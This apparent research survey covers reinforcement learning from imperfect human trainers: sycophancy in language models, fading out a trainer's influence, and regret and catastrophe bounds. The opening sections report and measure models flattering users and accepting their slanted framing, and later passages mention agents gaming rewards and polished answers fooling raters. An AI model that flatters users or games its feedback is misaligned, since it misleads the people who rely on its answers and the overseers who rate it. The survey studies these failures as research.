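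Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much they used the model. Because this trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem, it couldn't be expected to reveal it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they didn't specifically identify sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

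OpenAI then said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for stopping a release, even when users' ratings look good
- give more weight to its expert testers
- let volunteers try some models before release
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

These changes mostly add evidence that doesn't depend on immediate approval. The last one still relies on what users think, so it would help only where people eventually notice that an answer misled them. People would keep approving mistakes they never noticed, unless someone checked the answers against known ones.

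### Sycophancy in current models

OpenAI later changed its training as well. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the company's technical report on GPT-5 describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy. More recent models do well on simple tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used several, including one that checks whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. Of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method, each with about 30 answers, 22 produced no sycophantic answers and the other two had rates of 3.3% and 6.7%. These tests have probably become too easy to show differences between recent models.

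Subtler kinds of sycophancy are still common. On a sample of ten prompts about personal conflicts, *Narration-of-Thought* found that one of the same models, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the user's slanted framing in half of the cases where the user was in the wrong, though ten prompts are too few for a reliable rate. *FIGS* (2026) provides a more reliable one, from 390 multi-turn conversations with each of eight recent models. The failure rate ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed in roughly half of the conversations or more. In 94% of the failures, the sycophancy appeared only after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them.

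Telling the models to put accuracy first cut the rate of these failures from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. But the models also became cold when some warmth was the right response. Failures of that kind rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini and from 0.9% to 15.5% for Astra. The models can evidently correct people when told to, but they are worse at judging when a person needs correcting. A flat penalty on agreeable answers might cause the same coldness.

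Neither study compares models before and after preference training, so the failure rates don't show how much of the sycophancy came from trainers. Shapira and colleagues made that comparison for an older model and found more sycophancy afterward. The two studies also don't repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment, so it remains unclear how much preference training makes the mistakes of today's much stronger models harder to catch.

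Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions on matters such as investing and sharing money, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot, and the chatbot made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. A biased adviser can still be useful if it supplies real information and people allow for its flattery.

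A second version of the chatbot, which Conlon and Schwardmann had instructed to be more sycophantic, did less to bring people together than the ordinary version, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. If users' ratings follow the same pattern, training on them would not make models more sycophantic indefinitely. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the amount of agreement people like best. If so, users' ratings would give companies little reason to remove the sycophancy that remains.

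## Fading out the trainer's influence

If a task has its own reward, the agent can follow the trainer closely at first, when it has learned almost nothing, and then less and less until the trainer's weight is zero. In principle, the agent gets early help, and its final behaviour still depends only on the environment reward. A trainer who praised too much or misjudged some states would slow the agent's learning but would not change what it ended up doing.

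### Two sets of values and a shrinking weight

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021), in *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, gave this idea a precise form, known as PIES. The trainer can reward any action for any reason, and the agent keeps two separate sets of estimates:

- Q(s, a) is the usual action value. The agent learns it from the environment reward, with Sarsa.
- Φ(s, a) adds up the trainer's present and future rewards in the same way, but with the sign reversed, so approval makes Φ negative.

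The agent then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode (one attempt at the task) and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. With C = 5, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.

Suppose going forward is worth 5 and going back is worth 4, but the trainer wrongly favours going back, so Φ is −3 for going back and 0 for going forward. In the first episode, going back scores 4 + 3 = 7, and it continues to score higher than going forward until ξ drops to a third. If the agent's estimates are otherwise correct, it makes the mistake for 4 episodes with C = 5 and for 34 episodes with C = 50.

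Because Φ includes future approval, a trainer who praises too much can still cause a PIES agent to go in circles while ξ is high. Once ξ is zero, the agent receives only the environment's reward for circling.

Reducing the trainer's weight to zero isn't enough for the agent to find the best policy. The agent also has to keep trying every action in every state, while choosing the best-looking action more and more often. Its learning rate has to shrink, but slowly enough for later experience to correct early mistakes. The environment must also have no traps, since the agent can't learn any more about a state it can't get back to. Even then, the agent is only guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. Sarsa also estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, so while bad advice is steering the agent, its Q-values are estimates of how well that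 behaviour does.

### The error in an earlier method

A method that never distorted the agent's goal wouldn't need fading. Potential-based rewards have this property, but people don't naturally give feedback in that form. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from whatever feedback the trainer gave. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, learns Φ as PIES does, but uses it to pay the agent an extra reward at each step:

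F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)

The subscripts matter because Φ changes as the agent learns it. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do for a fixed potential, and −Φₜ(s, a) remains. The agent therefore learns Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a), so an action with a Φ of −1 looks 1 point better than it is, and more training doesn't remove the error. The leftover term seemed to disappear in the 2015 proof because the proof mistakenly used Φ₀, the potential at the start of training, which was zero. Harutyunyan also co-wrote the PIES paper, which reports the mistake.

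Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a grid of only four squares. The agent got 1 point for reaching the goal and had up to 100 steps per episode to do so. A bad trainer gave it 1 point for every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not settle on the best route, even when the researchers raised the initial rate of random moves from 10% to 50%.

Adding Φₜ back whenever the agent chooses an action corrects the error. With this correction, agents found the best route despite the bad trainer. But when a good trainer rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no trainer.

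The reason is that Φ was still changing. For one good move it was −0.09 after 10 episodes, −0.37 after 20 and −0.97 after 60. Suppose the agent's learned value still contains the bonus of 0.09 from episode 10. At episode 20 the correction subtracts 0.37, so the good move looks 0.28 worse than it is. The agents recovered once Φ settled, after about 50 episodes. By then the advice had slowed their learning, even though it was correct and the method was provably safe.

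PIES did better on the same grid. Its agents found the best route with either trainer, and the good trainer sped up their learning slightly. There was little room for improvement because an agent can learn a four-square grid in a few episodes without a trainer.

### The same feedback used in eight ways

PIES applies the trainer's feedback only when the agent chooses an action. Older evidence suggests that this is a good place for it. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, started with two people's feedback from earlier TAMER sessions in Mountain Car. One person was a typical trainer and the other was the best of 19. They fitted a model to each person's feedback and gave it, in eight different ways, to Sarsa agents that also received the environment reward. Each agent made 500 attempts. The table compares total reward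 with that of the best agent learning alone:

| How the agent used the feedback | Did its weight fade? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added to action values, only when choosing | Yes | Better, and the best of the eight |
| Feedback model sometimes chose the action | Yes | Better |
| Added to the reward | Yes | Better |
| Added to action values, when choosing and learning | No | Better |
| Used as the starting action values | No | No consistent gain |
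| Turned into a potential | No | Little effect |
| Offered as an extra action | No | Better with the best trainer, much worse with the typical one |
| Added to the description of the situation | No | Worse |

The feedback was the same throughout, so the method alone determined whether a sincere trainer helped or did harm. The trainer helped under all three methods with a fading weight. These methods multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each attempt, which halves it about every 34 attempts.

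Knox and Stone tested only one task, though, and both trainers were reasonably good. They also tried several strengths for most methods and reported the best. The experiment supports fading as a way to get the most out of decent feedback, but it doesn't show how well fading protects an agent from bad feedback.

### The schedule presupposes the answer

Someone has to choose C before training starts. On the four-square grid, PIES did best with C = 5 for the bad trainer and C = 50 for the good one. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes setting the speed "according to the quality of the advice". But the agent isn't given this information. If it were, it could follow good advice and ignore bad advice, and would hardly need a schedule.

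To roughly estimate the harm from a wrong guess, suppose bad advice causes the agent a loss proportional to ξ in each episode. Adding up the weights gives a total loss of (C + 1)/2 times the loss in the first episode, or 3 times with C = 5 and 25.5 times with C = 50.

Even with the bad trainer and C = 50, agents found the best route soon after ξ reached zero. With the good trainer, the choice of C made almost no difference, so C = 5 would have been safe on that grid, but it might not be elsewhere. In three larger tasks the best values were 100, 200 and 500, and 500 was the highest value that Behboudian and colleagues tried in that task. They tested only good advice in the larger tasks, so their evidence that PIES withstands bad advice comes entirely from the four-square grid.

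A recent experiment with language models shows a preset schedule helping with one trainer and doing harm with another. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, trained agents to do household tasks, shop online and carry out simulated science experiments. The trainer was a smaller language model that had already practised the tasks, and it gave feedback on every word or word fragment the agent produced. One group of agents used a schedule from *ATOD* (2026), which lowers the trainer's weight in a straight line. These are average success rates, with model sizes in billions of parameters:

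| Trainer and agent | No trainer | Constant weight | Preset fading | Fading by measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 7 | 53.0% | 39.1% | 49.7% | 64.8% |
| 1.5 and 14 | 61.9% | 40.9% | 47.7% | 66.3% |
| 3 and 7 | 53.0% | 51.2% | 61.2% | 64.7% |

Compared with having no trainer, preset fading left the agents worse off with the weaker trainer and better off with the stronger one. Part of the harm may come from the small weight that *ATOD* recommends keeping on the trainer to the end. The averages come from testing one finished agent three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

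### Letting results set the weight

The last column of that table shows the obvious reply, which is to let the agent's results decide. Huang and colleagues set the weight to

1 − (agent's recent score / trainer's score)

If the trainer succeeds 50% of the time and the agent 20%, the trainer's weight is 0.6. Once the agent catches up, the program permanently stops using the trainer. In a separate test, the trainer's feedback helped agents that were far behind it but held back those that had overtaken it.

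This rule needs a score for the trainer, which is easy to get when the trainer is a program. But a person who gives advice may never have done the task, and a useful coach may play worse than the pupil. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which adapts language models to a specialised field, does not need an overall score for the trainer. It keeps a trainer's answer only if that answer earns more reward than the best of the agent's own attempts. This requires a reward that can grade every answer. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) permanently switches guidance off once the agent's average reward is clearly rising. The designers chose the switching point after seeing where learning usually took off, so this rule also relied on knowledge of the task.

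*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) treats the decision as a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. Before each episode, the agent chooses whether to act on its own values or the trainer's, and afterwards records the environment reward it earned.

Choosing whichever option has produced more reward so far can go wrong because the agent is still learning. Satsangi and Behboudian illustrate this with one option whose reward always averages 0.5 and another whose reward starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 each time the agent picks it. The second option's reward reaches 0.5 after about 50 tries, but its average takes about 100. An agent that tried it in one episode out of twenty would need around 2,000 episodes to see that it was better, and the test lasted 1,000.

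The same thing happened on a 20-by-20 grid with a "friendly" trainer, who guided the agent to a nearby exit worth 5 points when the real goal was worth 100. Agents that relied on past rewards kept taking the 5 points. The influence of a friendly trainer with a mediocre plan was therefore harder to remove than that of an adversarial one, whose advice earned so little that the agents soon stopped following it.

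Satsangi and Behboudian propose three better rules. The simplest follows the trainer in about half the episodes until the trainer's average return falls below the agent's own, then drops the trainer permanently. This rule can discard a good trainer after an unlucky start. The other two forecast the eventual return of each option, allowing for uncertainty. With either of these two, the agent found the real goal despite the friendly trainer. All three rules sped up learning when the advice was good.

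The drawback is that the agent must use some episodes to test the trainer. On the large grid, the shortest route earned about 96 points, while an agent that wandered until the time limit lost 200. Each episode of adversarial advice could therefore lower the return by almost 300 points. Small differences in return also take many episodes to detect. Suppose returns were steady and ranged from 0 to 1. Using the uncertainty formula from one of the rules, with each bound set at 95%, the agent would need about 740 episodes of each option to distinguish two options whose average returns differed by 0.1. It would need about 30 of each if they differed by 0.5.

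The forecasts assume that returns never fall with practice and that practising one option doesn't affect the other. The second assumption can't be quite right, because the agent is supposed to learn from the episodes in which it follows the trainer.

### A separate weight for each state

Choosing by the episode means accepting or rejecting everything the trainer recommends, which is wasteful if the trainer is right in most places and wrong in a few. In *Soft Action Priors*, Centa and Preux instead have the program learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each state, which scales a bonus the agent earns for acting as the trainer would. The program adjusts the weight according to how well the bonus explains the gap between the agent's value estimates and the rewards it receives.

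The test used 1,000 random grids, with trainers that were experts except in a few states, where they gave the worst possible advice. Three such states were enough to make agents using the ordinary methods do worse than agents learning alone, although the experts had visited about 130 states during their own training. The bad states did tend to lie on the best route. Agents with adjustable weights still did better than agents learning alone.

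The adjustment was only partial. With three bad states, the average weight was 0.30 in those states and 0.43 in the others, so bad advice still had considerable influence on the agents. The method lacks PIES's guarantee because nothing forces the weights to zero.

The adaptive method beat learning alone in four of five simulated robot tasks. But the best setting for how fast its weights change depended on the trainer. Fast changes worked best where the ordinary method did badly, and slow changes generally worked well where that method did well. To choose the setting in advance, a designer would again need some idea of how good the advice was.

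### When help ends before the agent can manage alone

Fading can also do damage when the help is useful. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested PIES in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare. The help came from a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, not from a person's advice. Its weight fell to zero exactly halfway through training.

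The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped quickly as the weight approached zero and did not recover in the second half of training. They finished below agents that kept the full bonus throughout, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Perhaps the game's own points were too rare to maintain what the agents had learned. In that case the theory still holds, since an agent with unlimited time might eventually find the best policy, but half a training run wasn't enough.

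Methods based on potentials did no better. One of them adds the curiosity bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all at the last step. To cancel a bonus from the first step, it has to undo all the discounting since then, which means multiplying the bonus by about 23,000 if the discount factor is 0.99 and the episode has 1,000 steps. Agents trained with this method never scored a point.

Forbes and colleagues then tried keeping the bonus and changing it only where it would alter which action looks best. The correction depends on the agent's value estimates, which are poor early on, so their most successful version phased it in. This version beat the constant bonus (p = 0.038). The result suggests that an agent may be able to keep some of its help and still stay on the right task, though they haven't tested the method with human feedback.

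Short training runs make the problem worse. If C is 200 and the agent gets only 150 episodes, ξ is still about 0.26 in the last episode, and the guarantee never applies. Reaching zero only on the final step isn't ideal either. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) compares schedules for a language model trained for about 300 steps. The best schedule ended the trainer's guidance at step 200 and left the last third for learning from reward alone. It beat both constant guidance and guidance that faded to zero only at the end. A robot that can practise only a few dozen times may have too few episodes to set some aside for learning from reward alone.

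### What remains after the weight reaches zero

PIES keeps the trainer's influence in a separate set of values, so it can remove that influence cleanly. Many methods don't keep the two apart. If a program has written the advice into the action values, as with Golivand and colleagues' ladder tip, lowering a weight later doesn't remove it.

The agent's own experience may correct the values, but the effects of misplaced criticism can last much longer than those of misplaced praise. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 has two actions in a state and correctly values one at 4. If a trainer's praise has raised the value of the other from 3 to 10, the agent keeps choosing it, and the estimate drops below 4 after 19 tries. If criticism has lowered the value of a good action from 5 to 2, the estimate needs only 11 tries to rise above 4, but the agent now tries that action only through random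 moves. If it moves randomly 10% of the time, it picks the action in one out of twenty visits to the state, so 11 tries take about 220 visits, and the mistake is permanent if the random moves stop before then.

Neural networks add another difficulty, because they can lose some of their ability to learn. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 pieces of experience, then updated its network on them 100,000 times. After almost a million more steps of normal training, the agent still hadn't recovered. They call this the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience, which harms later learning.

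The later experience itself didn't cause the problem. In another test, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. When the researchers gave its stored experience to a fresh agent, that agent quickly approached the best possible performance.

Neither experiment involved a trainer, but a fading schedule gives the trainer the most influence at the start, when the agent is collecting the experience that could shape it most. Even after the trainer's influence has ended, the agent could in principle still be unable to learn from new experience.

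Nikishin and colleagues suggest periodically erasing the last layers of the network while keeping the stored experience. This raised typical scores by between a quarter and a third in three sets of tests. If the agent has a trainer, the new layers will relearn the trainer's mistakes when the program has saved only the sum of the environment reward and the trainer's reward. They can learn from the environment reward alone if the program saved it separately. Resetting can also be dangerous outside a simulator. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports significantly more failures during training when an agent in a safety-critical task was reset.

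Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* traces much of the original failure to value estimates that grow far too high, and shows that agents can keep learning without resets. Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, still found that the bias hurt performance, especially in complex tasks, and got better results by selectively altering the network's weights. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory with two causes. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, consider the causes unclear, but found that the amount of randomness in the agent's actions has a significant effect.

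The most relevant recent result for fading is in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026). In three simulated control tasks, agents' ability to learn declined fastest early in training. Countermeasures such as resets helped in the two harder tasks, but in the noisiest and hardest conditions, unstable value estimates did more damage than the gradual loss of learning ability.

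Language models have already learned from far more than 100 pieces of experience when reinforcement learning begins. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained a small image classifier on data in which some classes were rare, then rewarded it for correct answers. The more uneven the first stage had been, the longer the classifier took to master the rare classes. Large language models showed a similar pattern, improving mostly on problems they already handled well. Training on hard problems helped more with new abilities, but too much of it made the models forget easier ones. A trainer's early influence on such a model might also wear off slowly, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't test that.

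### Tasks with no other reward

Fading out the trainer's influence requires a second source of information about the task, and TAMER agents and language models trained only on people's preferences don't have one. Adjusting the trainer's influence based on results doesn't help them either, because their results are measured by the trainer's ratings, which can rise while the agent's work gets worse.

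The designers of an environment reward can fail to capture what they want, as Randløv and Alstrøm did when their bicycle agent learned to ride in circles. Knox and Stone call such a reward "flawless by definition", since it defines what counts as doing well, but here a trainer who notices the circling and punishes it is the more reliable guide. If the program fades that trainer out on schedule, the agent will go back to riding in circles.

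## How much bad advice can cost, and when the damage is permanent

Fading only guarantees that the agent will recover eventually. A stronger guarantee would limit how much reward the agent loses on the way, which is what regret measures. Let V* be the reward that the best policy can expect per attempt, and Vₖ what the agent's policy can expect on attempt k. After K attempts,

Regret(K) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K)

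If the agent never improves, its regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts, K. With many good learning methods, regret grows roughly like √K. Ignoring constants, an agent using such a method loses a total of 100 points over 10,000 attempts and 1,000 points over a million, so its average loss per attempt falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

A guarantee against bad advice should keep regret well below the bound for an agent learning alone when the advice is good, and at most a stated multiple of that bound when the advice is bad. The multiple shows how much harm the guarantee still allows.

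### Underrating the best action

Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, proved such a guarantee for advice in the form of predicted action values. The predictions might come from a simulator or a similar task, and the agent doesn't know how accurate they are. They help if they meet a condition called distillation, which requires that in every state the prediction for the best action be at least as high as that action's true value. Other predictions can be wrong, though overrating inferior actions makes the advice less useful.

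An example from the paper shows why the condition matters. Suppose the best of ten actions is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0.95. If the predicted value is 0.95 for all ten, nine predictions are correct, but they don't show which action is best. The agent's regret is on the order of 10/0.05 = 200, the same as with no advice. If the predictions are instead right about the best action and wrong about one of the others, nine are still correct, but regret is only on the order of 1/0.05 = 20.

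Underrating the best action is the more serious error because the agent may never try it and find out how good it is, as can happen with misplaced criticism.

Golowich and Moitra's algorithm is easiest to follow in a task with a single state. For the first λT of its T steps, the agent explores as it would without advice, choosing whichever action could plausibly have the highest value. After that, it moves each value predicted by the advice into the range its own experience supports, then picks the action with the highest adjusted value. If the prediction is 0.9 and its experience supports a value between 0.4 and 0.6, it uses 0.6. This is the reverse of fading, because the agent explores by itself before it relies on the advice.

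Let A be the number of actions, and G the number of inferior actions whose predicted value is at least the true value of the best one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is at most

√(GT) + √(λAT) if the predictions meet the condition

√(AT/λ) for any predictions at all

An agent learning alone can promise about √(AT). With 100 actions and a million steps, that is 10,000. If the predictions overrate one inferior action in this way, the bounds with advice are:

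| λ | Predictions meet the condition | Any predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.04 | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

At λ = 0.01, good advice cuts the bound by four fifths, and bad advice can multiply it by ten, so the guarantee limits harm but doesn't rule it out. The right choice of λ depends on how far the person choosing it trusts the advice, as it does with a fading schedule. In another version, the designer sets the largest regret they would accept, and the algorithm benefits from the advice as much as it can within that limit. The limit can't be lower than the regret the algorithm could guarantee without relying on the advice.

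Tasks with many states are harder because an error in one estimate spreads to the estimates for earlier steps. The guarantee has the same form, but the bound for arbitrary predictions contains a factor of H⁵, where H is the number of steps per attempt. If attempts are 20 steps long and we ignore constants, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the agent has taken over ten trillion steps per state-action pair. These results describe how regret grows over very long runs, not how much a particular agent will lose.

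### Advice with a forecast attached

*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that has a trusted policy, the baseline, and tries to improve on it using advice from a trainer it doesn't trust. The aim is to keep total cost low over one continuous run. A method is k-consistent if its expected cost with perfect advice is at most k times the lowest possible, and l-robust if its expected cost is at most l times the lowest possible however bad the advice is.

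Their agent compromises between the two policies. Suppose the baseline would steer straight ahead and the trainer recommends 10 degrees to the right. With a trust setting of 0.3, the agent steers 3 degrees to the right. It loses something on every step, whether the advice is perfect and it should follow it fully or the advice is terrible and it should ignore it. Li and colleagues prove that their method can't avoid this trade-off with a fixed trust setting, but their proof doesn't cover every possible way of using such advice.

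The trade-off nearly disappears if the trainer also forecasts costs. Say the trainer predicts that the rest of the run will cost 10. The next step costs 1, and the trainer then predicts another 12, for a total of 13, so the forecasts disagree by 3. The agent adds up these discrepancies and trusts the trainer less as the total grows. With perfect forecasts it achieves the lowest possible cost, and with bad ones its guarantee approaches the baseline's as the run gets longer. A person who says "turn right" doesn't usually supply a forecast, so the trade-off probably remains for most human advice. A beginner agent also has no trusted baseline to fall back on.

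### Counting the wrong answers

For trainers who compare attempts, the damage can be limited by the number of wrong answers. In Ni and Lai's *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the agent makes one attempt per episode, and a trainer says whether it was better than a fixed reference attempt. An adversary sees the honest answer and can reverse it before it reaches the agent, but only C times in K episodes. The agent sees only the final answers. Ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms, its regret is at most

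(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

- K is the number of episodes, and C is the largest number of reversed answers.
- d is the number of features that determine the reward, such as speed or distance from an obstacle.
- κ is the slowest rate at which the chance of preferring an attempt rises with its reward. When κ is small, an answer may reveal little about how much better an attempt was.
- α sets which outcomes count. At α = 1 the agent cares about its average result, and at α = 0.2 only about the average of its worst fifth.

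The first term comes from ordinary learning from comparisons, and the second comes from the reversed answers. With 10,000 episodes and α = 1, the terms are 100 and C, each multiplied by d/κ, so 20 reversed answers raise the bound by a fifth and 100 double it. With α = 0.2, the first term rises to about 224, and each reversed answer counts five times as much because the damage may fall on exactly the bad outcomes that matter.

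The agent limits the damage by giving less weight to a comparison when it knows little about the features involved, because a false answer there could change its estimates a lot. It sets the weight before it sees the answer. Ni and Lai tested this in a two-step task with 6,000 episodes, 20 reversed answers and four patterns of attack. When the agent knew how the environment behaved, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for an agent that allowed for the same number of false answers but weighted all comparisons equally.

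However, an agent that ignored the possibility of false answers sometimes had lower regret than the cautious ones. That depended on luck, because with 80 reversed answers, its set of plausible reward functions excluded the true one at some point in all ten trials. The cautious agents need an upper limit on C in advance, and their guarantee fails if that limit is too low.

The bound holds whichever C answers are wrong. When C is 20, it protects the agent equally against the 20 most damaging lies possible and 20 honest mistakes, so the agent doesn't need to know what the trainer intended or which trainer to blame.

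The number of errors matters, and a sincere trainer can make more of them than a saboteur. If polished work fools a trainer in 5% of comparisons, the trainer gives 500 wrong answers in 10,000 episodes and 50,000 in a million, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes. A saboteur who can reverse only 20 answers in total soon matters much less.

### Several imperfect trainers

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, use a finer measure of error that suits honest bias. If an ideal trainer would prefer an attempt with probability 70% and the actual trainer does so with probability 65%, that comparison adds 0.05 to the trainer's total. No trainer's total may exceed ω. With M trainers who each judge every comparison, and an environment whose behaviour the agent already knows, regret grows like

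√(K/M) + ω

With 10,000 episodes, going from one trainer to 25 cuts the first term from 100 to 20 but leaves ω unchanged. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case and ignoring logarithms, no method can do better than the larger of the two terms. So when all 25 trainers overrate the same polished answer, a better way of combining their ratings can't be relied on to correct the error. If each trainer is off by 0.05 on every comparison, ω is 500 after 10,000 episodes and keeps growing in proportion to K, so no method can guarantee that the average loss will shrink to zero.

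A poor method can make the damage much worse. If an agent pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased, its regret can grow like ω√K. With ω = 10 and K = 10,000 episodes, that is 1,000, compared with about 110 when the agent has one trainer and uses a method that allows for bias. The trainer is equally sincere and biased in both cases, so the difference comes from the method.

The better method again needs to be given an upper limit on the bias. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M), because up to that point bias adds no more loss than ordinary learning does. If the true bias is larger, the guarantee no longer holds. If the agent also has to learn how the environment behaves, it incurs a further loss, which extra trainers don't reduce because they all judge the same attempts.

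Neither of these agents receives a reward from the environment. They are still partly protected from bad feedback, but only because someone has limited in advance how bad it can be.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

These guarantees all assume that the agent can recover from a mistake. Most of the agents start afresh on each attempt, so a disaster ruins only one attempt. Li and colleagues' agent never restarts, but its baseline must be able to gradually undo the effects of earlier wrong moves. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning methods with regret guarantees essentially rely on trying every possible behaviour, which would be unsafe for a robot at the top of a staircase.

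Suppose the robot consults a sincere trainer who is right 999 times out of 1,000, and every slip sends it down the stairs, where it breaks. Its chance of surviving 1,000 consultations is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chance of surviving 5,000 consultations is below 1%. For a 95% chance of surviving 1,000, the trainer could slip only about once in 19,500 consultations.

Fading the trainer out after the fall doesn't help, because learning can't repair a broken robot. Doing so after 100 consultations would raise the robot's chance of surviving the trainer's advice to 90%, but it would then have to use the stairs on its own with less experience.

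A low average error rate isn't enough either. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps is wrong only 1% of the time, but if each mistake has a 5% chance of being fatal, its chance of survival is about 0.6%. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and aims for an agent that does nearly as well overall as its trainer. The paper also considers adding up the irreversible damage. In that version, the agent's total regret, not just its average, must approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

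Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its trainer for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the trainer's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a task without catastrophes, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as runs get longer. They measure regret against the trainer, though, so the guarantee doesn't protect the agent from the trainer's own mistakes.

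An agent without a trainer may be able to protect itself by declining to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives a cautious algorithm whose average regret approaches zero even though a single action can do irreparable harm. The result requires that the situations the agent meets come from a fixed distribution. The paper also proves two limits on what caution can achieve.

### A trainer who is "merely sane"

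An agent that copies a safe trainer will also copy the trainer's mediocre habits. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) describes an agent that can do better than its trainer without testing dangerous actions for itself. At each step, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the trainer and watches what happens. It receives the environment reward in both cases.

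The trainer has to meet two conditions in every state:

- The trainer never takes a catastrophic action, meaning one that permanently lowers the reward the agent can achieve in the long run.
- The trainer takes a nearly optimal action with a probability above some fixed number ε.

With ε = 0.1, the trainer can waste time on almost nine steps out of ten.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the trainer behaves. From time to time it picks one at random, according to their current probabilities, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before acting, it checks whether the trainer might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because the trainer never does anything catastrophic. If no suitable action passes the check, the agent delegates to the trainer.

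Suppose the robot isn't sure whether it is looking at a ramp or a staircase, and a ramp would be the best way down. If the trainer goes straight ahead, it is a ramp. If the trainer keeps taking the long way round, a staircase becomes more likely, because under the second condition a sane trainer would use a ramp at least some of the time. The robot learns about the stairs without trying them.

The expected number of delegations has an upper limit that depends on how readily the agent discards unlikely hypotheses but not on how long it runs. With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and about a 1% chance that the delegation rule discards the true hypothesis, Kosoy's formula gives a limit of about 61,000 delegations, though the actual number could be much lower.

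Kosoy then proves that, even with traps and a mediocre trainer, the agent comes close to the best possible average reward when it plans far enough ahead. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^¼. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is at most 0.1 when γ is 0.9999. Lowering that bound to 0.01 requires a γ of 0.99999999, which means planning about 10,000 times further ahead.

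The first condition is strict enough to exclude a sincere person who slips once in 1,000 times. Over tens of thousands of delegations, such a person would almost certainly lead the agent into a trap. Kosoy admits that even a version limited to states where the trainer is reliable is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". The conditions don't depend on intent either. A trainer who hoped the agent would fail would still count as sane if they avoided every trap and took a good action one time in five.

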